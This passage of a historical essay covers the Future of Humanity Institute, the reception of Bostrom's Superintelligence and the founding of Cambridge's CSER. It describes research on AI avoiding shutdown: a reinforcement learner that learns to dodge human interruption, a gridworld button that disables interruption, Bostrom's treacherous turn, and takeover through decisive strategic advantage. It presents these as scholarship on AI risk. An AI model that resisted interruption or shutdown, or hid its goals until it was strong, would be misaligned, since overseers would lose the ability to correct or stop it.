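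Some of this work was good philosophy. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord published the "reversal test" in *Ethics*, a leading journal. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence. The test is to ask them whether it would be good to lower it. A person who rejects both changes must believe the present level happens to be about the best possible, and needs to explain why. If they can't, they may simply prefer whatever already exists.

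Staff also found ways of writing about existential risk that scientific journals would accept. In *Nature* in 2005, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark asked how often natural disasters destroy whole planets. Earth's long survival alone cannot show that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. They instead used when Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

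Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg later considered what to make of a scientific argument that some disaster is extremely unlikely. The argument itself may be wrong, so the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth. If one such calculation in a thousand is badly wrong, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand, the possibility of such an error alone adds a one-in-a-million risk, a thousand times the figure the physicists calculated. Ord and his colleagues applied this reasoning to real safety studies of accelerators and found them, in Sandberg's words, "somewhat flawed".

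By its own count, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, and had another 32 papers in preparation. The journal papers alone were a remarkable output for a director and three researchers, and show that they could satisfy editors and referees. But Sandberg admits that they may have done a fair amount of the research to fulfil grants, and that some people worried about a lack of focus. He quotes a LessWrong commenter who blamed a shortage of unrestricted money and argued that FHI had to chase "academic funding pots", which led to less relevant work that might then put off private donors.

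The insurance research is the clearest case of work done for money, though the two accounts of it differ. Ough writes that "in the early days" FHI was obliged to do it because the reinsurance company Amlin paid part of its costs. Sandberg presents the work as a collaboration on an important problem and dates Amlin's £0.9 million in funding to 2013–2016. By 2013, FHI was eight years old and had already turned to AI. Sandberg's dates are probably right, because they are more specific and he also gives the amounts. If so, FHI was still taking on work outside its main interests well after its first few years.

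Insurers rely on the same few computer models of hurricanes and other catastrophes, so an error in one model could hit many companies at once. FHI's researchers also studied how checking for errors can bias a model. If people look for mistakes only when a result surprises them, they miss the mistakes that produce expected results. In 2015 the researchers completed a scoring system for this kind of systemic risk. Sandberg concedes that the subject was not a natural fit for FHI, which later handed it to another group at Oxford.

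### The turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote accompanying papers. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety in 2011 and 2012. It moved away from human enhancement partly because AI seemed more urgent and partly because the two sides of the enhancement debate had settled into fixed positions.

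Ough connects FHI's turn to AI with the revival of AI research in the early 2010s. Sandberg's chronology suggests a different cause, because in 2009 most mainstream thinkers did not believe AI was advancing quickly. If his dates are right, FHI made the change mainly because of its own arguments, and progress in machine learning made the decision look better afterwards.

The Martin School provided another £1.2 million, covering 2012 to 2014, for the programme on future technology that had brought Müller to Oxford. In the programme's best-known work, which was unrelated to extinction, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne devised a way of estimating which occupations computers could take over. This led to the claim that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. Sandberg says the claim is widely cited and widely misunderstood.

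Many people who built AI systems doubted that there was any science in AI safety. Sandberg writes that FHI's staff began to attend and publish at AI conferences partly in response to this scepticism and partly out of real interest.

### What "Safely Interruptible Agents" showed

In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind presented *Safely Interruptible Agents* at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which the Future of Humanity Institute described as one of the most prestigious in machine learning. The paper concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They asked how to keep such a system from learning to avoid or seek human interruptions.

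Their main example is a warehouse robot. It receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is caught outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, and it receives no reward. Working outside therefore brings an average reward of at most 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. It learns this unintended behavior because it treats the human's intervention as part of the task.

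Orseau and Armstrong proposed to make the interruption a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. At each step, the robot follows a special interruption policy with probability θ × I, and otherwise follows its ordinary policy. I depends on the situation and is high when, for example, someone has pressed the button. θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1. Starting below 1 means the robot sometimes ignores an interruption, so it can explore enough to learn its task. Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

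Whether this works depends on how the system learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new situation s′, they update it as follows:

- Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]
- Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

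Here α sets the speed of learning and γ the discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whatever the system does next. Sarsa uses the action the system actually takes. If a person forces the robot to do something unrewarding, Sarsa therefore lowers the value it assigns to the steps that led there, while Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

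They also gave a simple example of what can happen when a system takes interruptions into account. One route gives 1 point per step but exposes the system to interruption, and the other gives 0.9 and does not. With rewards discounted by half at each step, the first route is worth 2 if nobody interrupts, but less than 1.75 if interruptions come at least half the time. The second is worth 1.8. A system that maximises its reward will then choose the second route to avoid being interrupted, much as Omohundro expected his chess robot to resist being switched off.

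The paper also describes an idealised learner, too demanding for any real computer to run, that can be made safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong present it as a counter-example to the worry, which they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent system might resist shutdown. The result shows that such resistance is not inevitable, but it does not refute instrumental convergence, since Bostrom had claimed only that many intelligent agents would probably preserve themselves.

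The guarantees are narrow, however. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already given the system the right rewards, which is much of the alignment problem. Their proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also require that the system can get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is irreversible. And the results hold only in the limit of endless learning, so they don't guarantee how the system behaves before then. Newspapers called the idea a red button for dangerous AI, but it is harder to train a system that has no reason to interfere with such a button than to install one.

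Other researchers soon used the definition. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which appeared at NIPS, extended it to several systems learning together. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small computer game in which a system can step on a button that disables the interruption, and passes if it avoids the button. This work answered sceptics better than another philosophical argument would have, because they could check the proofs and run the test themselves, and could accept both without believing that superintelligence was coming.

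### Who paid

FHI's income rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence* in 2014. The figures below come mainly from Sandberg, and the details of the last two grants come from Open Philanthropy.

| Period | Funder | Amount | Basis of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School | £1.3m | University school with a donor who favoured FHI |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School | £1.2m | Further round from the same school |
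| 2012–2014 | One private donor | £225,000 | Gift to supplement the second round |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9m | Company paying for research on its own problem |
| Before 2016 | A few private individuals | £760,000 | Gifts |
| 2015 | European Research Council | €2m | Open academic competition |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | Foundation that shared FHI's concerns |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | The same foundation |

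Sandberg divides FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares add up to 100% without the European grants or the Future of Life Institute's 2015 money, so they can't cover all the institute's income. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) puts the annual budget at about £1 million, most of it from academic grants. FHI also wrote that year of the "large block academic grants" it depended on.

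The European Research Council grant is the best evidence in the table of approval from outside the group, because Bostrom had to compete for it against scholars with no interest in his subject. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) describes the aim as finding a better guide to decisions than the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back from a possibly dangerous technology until they understand it. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Bostrom planned to combine work on moral and scientific uncertainty and test the results on geoengineering, biotechnology and machine intelligence.

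AI was one of three examples. The Future of Humanity Institute correctly told its readers that the grant would let it continue its work on existential risk, but the Council had backed a project in decision theory. The earlier European funding, for ENHANCE, was for a different subject. Both awards show that FHI's staff could win funding from academic panels when they presented their interests as part of a recognised problem, without the panels having to decide whether AI might destroy humanity.

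Bostrom's team did use the money for work on the larger question. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* credits the project with Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", on the possibility that some level of technology would devastate civilisation unless countries coordinated to prevent it. The project also supported a long report on advanced AI by the engineer Eric Drexler, who had joined FHI in 2011. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that people could get most of the benefits of superintelligence from a collection of specialised services, with little need for a single agent pursuing its own goals. This was a serious challenge to the picture in Bostrom's book.

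Open Philanthropy used different criteria. Its reasons for the 2017 grant included the originality of Bostrom's thinking and the staff's "values aligned with effective altruism", a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. An academic panel would not normally count shared values in an applicant's favour. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for the foundation, had also co-written FHI reports in 2014. The grant is therefore good evidence that well-informed allies admired the institute, but not that others did.

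Open Philanthropy supported FHI but had reservations about it. It thought that junior researchers got too little guidance, that much of FHI's most important work depended on Bostrom, and that extra money might therefore bring steeply diminishing returns. A year after the paper on interruptibility, it also considered the institute's skills in machine learning "somewhat limited", which could damage FHI's credibility or lead it to miss important points. FHI planned to put £1 million of the grant into its reserves so that it could offer people jobs before knowing whether its next academic application had succeeded.

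The £13.3 million of 2018 was a maximum. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* describes awards of up to £13.4 million over three years, partly conditional on successful hiring, and gives the amount committed as $12.25 million, or between £9 million and £10 million. Sandberg writes that the donation was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, but that a large part remained unspent because the faculty was at first unable, and later unwilling, to process enough appointments.

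### From four people to forty

Open Philanthropy's money paid for people in subjects beyond philosophy. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up its Governance of AI Program. The program was based on the concern that even if researchers discovered how to build safe AI, companies and governments might not use the method. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled part of this problem as a race to build a powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking less care. In the model, teams have more reason to neglect safety when the winner takes everything.

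Dafoe's research agenda followed in 2018. That year Jeffrey Ding published a report on China's AI capabilities that disputed common beliefs about the country's competition with the United States. A large group also published a report on malicious uses of AI, which had begun with a workshop at FHI. Governance eventually became the institute's largest team. Its staff could draw on political science and the history of earlier technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and much of their work did not depend on whether superintelligence was close.

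FHI also began to train young researchers. In 2018 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, launched the Research Scholars Programme, which gave them two years at the institute. He did so because many applicants for FHI's jobs had seemed too narrow in their interests. A new scholarship scheme supported Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. These students earned ordinary Oxford degrees under ordinary examiners, and FHI offered no degree of its own in existential risk.

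By October 2019 the offices in Littlegate House were so full that staff put desks wherever they would fit. Despite its growth, FHI remained unlike the faculty around it. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers from outside philosophy, although FHI increasingly needed them. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". In its first years FHI had too little money to ignore the faculty's standard. With Open Philanthropy's support it no longer had to meet that standard, but it still needed the faculty's approval to hire anyone.

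## Oxford University Press publishes Superintelligence, 2014

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* set out the case for existential risk from AI at book length and made Bostrom famous. It began as the AI chapter of the book he started in 2009. Sandberg recalls that the chapter became a separate book because the problem of self-improving AI turned out to be much deeper than Bostrom had expected. Bostrom had an early manuscript ready by January 2011, more than three years before publication.

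### How the press decides

Oxford University Press had accepted the book by November 2013 and published it in Britain on 3 July 2014. The press is a department of the University of Oxford, which also employed Bostrom, but working for the university does not get an author's book accepted. Under the procedure the press describes today, an author submits a proposal with any sample chapters, and an editor who likes it sends the material to outside readers. The press normally wants at least two readers for a straightforward scholarly book and more for a complicated one. Editors do not approach anyone in the author's own faculty, and they try to avoid recent colleagues.

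The readers know who the author is. They comment on the author's expertise, the quality of the research, what the book would add to existing work and who would want to read it. The author answers their criticisms in writing. If the editor is satisfied, the proposal and the reports go to the Delegates, who are senior professors at Oxford and elsewhere. The editor can offer a contract only if the Delegates approve.

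The Delegates of Oxford University Press meet every fortnight in term. Louise Richardson, who chaired them as Oxford's Vice-Chancellor, wrote in the press's *Foreword by the Vice-Chancellor* (2022) that they sometimes argue for publishing a book "with whose arguments they strongly disagree". A Delegate can therefore approve a book as worth reading while thinking its conclusion false.

Oxford's peer reviewers may also see only part of the text. University presses usually require reviews of the complete manuscript before publication, according to the Association of University Presses' handbook on peer review (AUPresses, 2023), but Oxford's Delegates can approve a proposal. *Superintelligence* had existed in draft for almost three years when the press bought it, so its reviewers could well have had most of the book. The press keeps their reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell what they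 thought of any particular chapter.

Oxford's imprint is therefore evidence that a few qualified people found the book competent, original and worth selling, but not that anyone tested each claim. Bostrom himself called the book "likely to be seriously wrong and misleading" in his preface, which Häggström (2014) quotes. But he thought the alternatives in the literature were substantially worse, including the "null hypothesis" that people could safely ignore superintelligence for the time being.

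Oxford University Press also expected to sell the book outside universities. It priced the hardback at £18.99, far below the usual price of a specialist monograph, and lists the book under general interest on its Australian site.

### From human-level AI to catastrophe

Bostrom's argument is a chain of conditional steps. He starts with the ways people might produce an intellect far beyond their own: artificial intelligence, detailed emulation of human brains, genetic selection, connections between brains and computers, and better networks of people and machines. He thinks AI would eventually go furthest, because programmers can copy software, edit it and give it more hardware, which they can't do with a brain.

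Drawing on a survey of experts, Bostrom concludes that human-level machine intelligence has a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century, though it might come much sooner or much later. He also warns that people may misjudge how close it is. Following Yudkowsky, he places the village idiot and Einstein, who seem far apart to a human observer, almost side by side on a scale that runs from a mouse to a superintelligence. A machine might take decades to reach the village idiot's level and then very little time to pass Einstein's.

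How little time depends on what Bostrom calls the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He expresses its speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human programmers supply most of the effort. The system's own work begins to contribute more than theirs at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, and each improvement after that increases the effort available for the next.

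Whether an explosion follows depends on recalcitrance, the denominator of the ratio. Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, and the effort it can apply is proportional to its ability. If recalcitrance stays constant and ability doubles in the first year, it doubles every year, and after ten years the system is about a thousand times as capable. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and ability grows by the same amount each year. If growth starts at the same speed as in the first case, the system is only about eight times as capable after ten years.

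Bostrom suggests several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the crossover. For example, a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb a library, and if the software were the last piece to be discovered, there would already be plenty of hardware to run it on. He does not rule out a slow takeoff, but he considers a fast or moderate one more likely.

The speed matters because it affects who ends up in control. If a takeoff lasts decades, rivals can copy the leader and governments can intervene. If it lasts a week, the first project may finish before the second has begun. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A machine in this position could start without an army. If it were extraordinarily good at planning, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology or making money, it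 could use any one of these abilities to obtain the others.

Bostrom then brings in the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, which he had published two years earlier. Great intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and many goals would give a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. If a machine with such a goal also had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could stop it. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a weak machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer needed to. Bostrom calls this change of behaviour the treacherous turn.

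Designers could give a machine a harmless-sounding goal and still fail. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, quotes an example from Stuart Armstrong of FHI. An AI told to keep humans safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". The machine in this example understands its instructions, but its designers left out most of what they wanted.

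Bostrom calls the task of preventing such outcomes the control problem, which takes up most of the second half of the book. One approach is to limit what the machine can do, such as by isolating it, restricting its abilities or installing tripwires that shut it down. He thinks such measures might help for a while but would be unreliable against a machine much more intelligent than the people containing it. The other approach is to choose the machine's goals. Programmers can't just type in "happiness", because any definition they give must reduce to operations that a computer can carry out. Bostrom considers indirect methods, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

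Bostrom wanted researchers to find a solution before anyone built the machine. The owl on the cover comes from a fable in the book, retold by Ough, in which sparrows set out to find an owl egg so that the grown owl can help them build nests. One of them, Scronkfinkle, thinks they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others ignore him, and Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so moderate doubts about each can add up. Someone who gave each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about a 33% chance. That is still a very large risk of human extinction, and people would not necessarily be safe if one step failed. In a chapter on worlds with many competing AI systems, for instance, Bostrom describes outcomes that could also be very bad for humans. But he gives no probability for the whole chain, so readers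 can't tell how much doubt about any step he would accept.

### What referees had already seen

Some of the book had been through peer review. The chapter on the theses about goals and means shares its title with Bostrom's 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will", and his discussion of machines that only answer questions draws on the paper he wrote with Armstrong and Sandberg. He and Shulman had also published an article in *Global Policy* on selecting embryos for intelligence, which the book discusses as an alternative to AI.

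Other material in the book came from less demanding publications. Bostrom had introduced his best-known example, an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because somebody asked it to make them, in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Wiley-Blackwell reprinted the paper in 2009 in the anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*.

The chapters on takeoff and decisive strategic advantage had no obvious forerunner in a refereed journal. Bostrom needed them to argue that the danger was likely and not merely possible, and they rested on claims about computer science and economics. Referees had therefore mostly checked the philosophical parts, which were already the strongest.

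Bostrom received plenty of informal criticism. In his acknowledgements he thanks several dozen people, including Chalmers, Parfit, Russell, Hassabis, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Elon Musk. Not all of them agreed with him. Three weeks after the book came out, for example, Hanson published a blog post, "I Still Don't Get Foom", rejecting the idea of a rapid takeover by one project. But most of those thanked already took the subject seriously, and several of the people who praised the book in public had been in contact with Bostrom beforehand.

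### Musk, Gates and the bestseller list

Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and suggested that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it too. Sam Altman, who had recently taken over the start-up programme Y Combinator and would later run OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI, according to Ough. Parfit reportedly considered it an important work.

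On the web page for his later book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) describes *Superintelligence* as a New York Times bestseller. It ranked seventeenth on the newspaper's list of science books for August 2014, which is remarkable for a book with differential equations, though lower than "New York Times bestseller" may suggest.

Parfit was the only scholar among these admirers, and he was a friend of Bostrom's who worked on ethics. Musk and Gates knew a great deal about technology companies, but their praise did not show whether a claim about takeoff speeds was right. It did bring the book to people with money and power. Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, and in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

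The book's fame also revived the old complaint that the idea came from fiction. Wilks (2019) argued in a lecture that science fiction had helped motivate the idea's revival in Bostrom's book. *Machine Smart*, a favourable review in Issues in Science and Technology, put the book in a tradition that runs from the golems of the Talmud to the novels of Isaac Asimov and Vernor Vinge, and remarked that philosophers now "have their turn". Both were probably right about the idea's history, but that doesn't settle whether Bostrom's reasons for it were good. The scholarly reviewers are more useful on that question.

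### The reviews in scholarly journals

Philosophers reviewed the book respectfully. In *Minds and Machines*, Paul Thorn, of the University of Düsseldorf, called it "a systematic and scholarly study" and wrote that if its arguments were correct, it dealt with a very important field. He praised the quality of the work but left open whether its arguments were correct.

Brundage, then at Arizona State University, went further in his review, judging that Bostrom had demolished the null hypothesis and that the book was by far the best work on its subject. He also complained that newspaper columnists kept rebutting a claim Bostrom had not made by pointing out how limited current AI was. Bostrom had argued that people should start on the control problem decades ahead because it might take so long to solve. Brundage did not work at FHI when he wrote the review, but he joined it later.

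Brundage was less impressed by the final chapters. Bostrom proposes that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage found the first principle hard to disagree with, but thought Bostrom said little about which technologies he meant or how anyone could change their pace, and did not explain how to persuade competing companies to cooperate.

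Brundage did not think that Bostrom had settled the question of takeoff, and he reported doubts about it. Hanson argued that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good components. He saw no single place to improve it, so he doubted that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, found surprisingly little evidence that a technology improves faster when people put more money into it, although Bostrom's ratio implies that extra effort should have a large effect.

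The third doubt came from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who suspected that intelligence might reach a limit as problems grew exponentially more complex. He suggested that this could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent even though their brains are bigger than ours. Bengio said that nobody knew enough to do more than guess. He later became one of the most prominent scientists warning of the dangers of advanced AI.

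Hanson's objection has held up best of the three. Since 2014 several companies have stayed close together at the front of AI research, partly by learning from one another's methods, which fits his account better than Bostrom's. This does not refute Bostrom, whose claim is about what would happen once AI systems do most of that research themselves, but it does mean that his readers should not treat a decisive strategic advantage as the normal result of being first.

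### Ernest Davis and the reply from MIRI

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote the most hostile of the early scholarly reviews, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the four-page review in 2015, so the book's argument had at last reached a leading journal read by AI researchers.

Davis thought the first three chapters were the best survey of possible routes to superintelligence that he had seen, but he attacked nearly everything that followed. MIRI published a long reply on its website, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which called the review one of the more substantive critiques of the institute's core assumptions. In the review, Davis thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, for comments on his draft.

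He accused Bostrom of basing the argument for a quick takeoff on the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow almost without limit. MIRI pointed out that Bostrom offers his equations "for illustration only". One of the curves goes to infinity after 18 months, and Bostrom himself says that physical limits would intervene. MIRI also turned to Chalmers's version, which requires only that some ability, such as programming, can improve itself and raise other abilities with it. This answers the charge that the argument makes no sense without a single scale, but Bostrom must then also show that skill at programming would quickly bring skill at politics, science and war.

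Davis also doubted that more intelligence must mean correspondingly more power. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them. He argued that a faster machine only saves time, because a slower one can do everything it does if people are willing to wait.

MIRI replied that saving time is what would make the machine dangerous. Transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Artificial scientists who thought a million times faster than humans would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. The arithmetic is right, and in a contest the slower side can't take the extra time that Davis allows. But thinking is only part of science. MIRI conceded in a footnote that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, construction time and materials might matter more than the speed of thought, and people would have more opportunity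 to notice. This concession further weakens Bostrom's claim that a machine could overpower humanity within days, which was already his weakest.

The sharpest disagreement was about ethics. Davis thought that understanding contemporary human morality was "one of the easier problems facing AI". Bostrom himself expected a superintelligence to be a master manipulator, which would require it to know what people consider right and wrong. Davis asked why it would then be so hard to get it to behave accordingly. He proposed that designers pick a group of admirable people who are now dead, so that the machine can't influence them, and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

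MIRI answered that a machine can understand a morality without adopting it, just as people can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. It also argued that programmers who install Davis's rule before the machine is intelligent must define "disapprove" in code. If they wait until it can understand the word, it may already have other goals, and they would have to trust it to adopt the rule.

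Davis better predicted how well AI systems would understand morality. Systems that learn from enormous quantities of human writing can describe ordinary moral standards in detail, and nobody had to define those standards in terms of memory registers. MIRI had the better argument about motivation, since a system that can describe a rule may still break it when it has something to gain. Davis's objection therefore makes the control problem look easier than Bostrom thought only where it concerns understanding moral standards, not where it concerns the motivation to follow them.

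His final suggestion was an off switch or, more dramatically, a small grenade hidden inside the machine, out of its reach. This would deal with a robot that tried to disable the switch, but not with the case Bostrom worried about, in which the robot gave nobody a reason to press the switch until it was too late.

Even so, Davis agreed that general AI was potentially dangerous. He was willing to support restrictions that would stop research well short of human intelligence, a stronger measure than any Bostrom recommends. But he rejected the idea that people had to accept nearly omnipotent machines in their future and could only try to make them moral.

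### Later work on the three theses

After the first reviews, philosophers began to criticize the argument in journals with no connection to FHI, whereas Drexler's alternative to Bostrom's single powerful agent had come from inside the institute. In these later papers, the philosophers mostly questioned whether the individual theses justified the conclusions Bostrom drew from them, rather than disputing his forecasts.

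Vincent Müller, who had helped to run FHI's AI conferences, and Michael Cannon published "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" in *Ratio* in 2022. They argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will overtake humans and escape their control is about general intelligence, the whole range of what human minds can do, while the claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal is only about instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end. But general intelligence, they say, includes the ability to think about one's goals and decide that some of them are stupid. A superintelligence with this ability might abandon a goal such as making paperclips.

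The ambiguity is real, and many popular versions of the argument switch between the two senses. But Bostrom can avoid it by using the instrumental sense throughout. A machine that was superhuman at planning, science and persuasion would be dangerous whether or not it ever reconsidered its goals. If it did reconsider them, it would have to judge them by some standard, which might not favour humans. Müller and Cannon therefore do not defeat the argument, but their objection means its defenders must show that instrumental skill alone would be enough to take control.

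Thorstad's 2024 paper is a stronger objection. It gives evidence from drugs and semiconductors that research gets harder as a field advances, which in Bostrom's terms means that recalcitrance rises. But Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance apply mainly to a short period around the crossover. A machine can learn what is in the library only once, and it can take over idle hardware only until none is left. These gains might produce a sudden jump without sustained exponential growth. Thorstad's objection succeeds against anyone who assumes sustained growth, but a single large jump might be enough for Bostrom, whose argument requires one project to get far enough ahead once.

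J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's other main premise in "Instrumental Divergence", published in *Philosophical Studies*. Bostrom had listed means that would be useful for a wide range of goals, but he had not calculated how wide. Gallow used decision theory to ask what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. At first sight, such an agent should have no tendency, since for every set of desires that an action serves, there is another that it frustrates. For example, the agent is as likely to want a world without itself as a world with itself.

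Gallow found that such an agent is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later. He found no similar bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe.

This objection is effective against the claim that almost any goal a machine might have would lead to disaster, but less effective against the fear that the goals machines actually get will do so. Companies choose those goals, and they want systems that finish long, difficult tasks, most of which are easier with computing power, money and continued operation. This reply replaces an argument about all possible minds with one about engineering and commerce, which philosophers can't settle by themselves.

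In 2025 the same journal published "A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence", in which Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping the goal does not violate this requirement and is not irrational.

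They are right that giving up a goal need not be an error in reasoning. A person who stops wanting to be a concert pianist has no reason to keep practising scales. But Bostrom's claim is about an agent whose goal has not yet changed. An agent that still wants to cure a disease, and can see that a proposed modification would make it stop trying, has a reason to prevent the modification. Gallow's calculation supports Bostrom on this point, because it showed a bias towards keeping one's desires.

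## Cambridge: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

By the time Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was advising a second university centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. While FHI had grown up around one philosopher's ideas, CSER had three founders who did not all have the same main worry. They said openly that they wanted to use Cambridge's name to make the subject respectable.

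### A philosopher, a programmer and an astronomer

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype. Price (2013) recalls in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds against AI, and that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard of the intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone in the software business who considered it so urgent.

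Tallinn had got the idea from Yudkowsky. He had sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company and was looking for something to do when he came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he wrote a program to download Yudkowsky's writings, put them in order and format them for his iPhone, then spent most of a year reading them. He emailed Yudkowsky, and they talked for four hours in a café in Millbrae, California. Soon afterwards he began giving money to MIRI. He was also once an investor in DeepMind and one of its directors, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre that grew out of CSER. The argument Price heard in the taxi had come almost straight from Yudkowsky's website, but it impressed Price because a successful engineer was making it.

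Price was moving from Sydney to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He already knew Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who was Master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. Whitehead reports in *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* that Rees, in a 2003 book, had put the chance that civilisation would end this century as high as 50%. Rees worried mainly about biotechnology. Price thought he could be useful as a "catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. He and Rees invited Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, and when the three met there they agreed to set up a centre.

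Price did not share all of Tallinn's pessimism, but he argued in the New York Times that accidents shaped the human brain in ways that would not constrain machines. The brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on roughly 1,000 calories a day, and evolution had to build it from what already existed. Even with these limits, it has allowed people to dominate the planet. Machines might one day do what brains do much faster and better, and Price saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through the change in good shape. He asked people who thought machines could never get that far whether a machine could do what a fish does, or an early mammal. Wherever they drew the line, he wanted to know what biology did next that no machine could do.

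This is a good reply to people who say that human-level AI is impossible, because they then have to name the obstacle. It gives no reason to think that such AI is close or that a disaster is likely. Price knew this and claimed no great expertise. When the journalist Richard Sergay later asked him how big the risks from AI and synthetic biology were, he called them non-negligible and guessed between 0 and 10%. He was arguing that somebody ought to study the risks, which is much easier to defend than a forecast.

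### Lending Cambridge's reputation

In June 2012 the founders put up a website with a statement of their aims, preserved in the Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012). They wanted the subject to benefit from a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and of "the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence". When the University of Cambridge announced the project that November, Price asked what better place than Cambridge there could be to give these issues the "academic respectability" they deserved. In *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), he said that people tended to regard AI risk as "a flakey concern" and that he and his colleagues were trying to push it forward "in the respectable scientific community".

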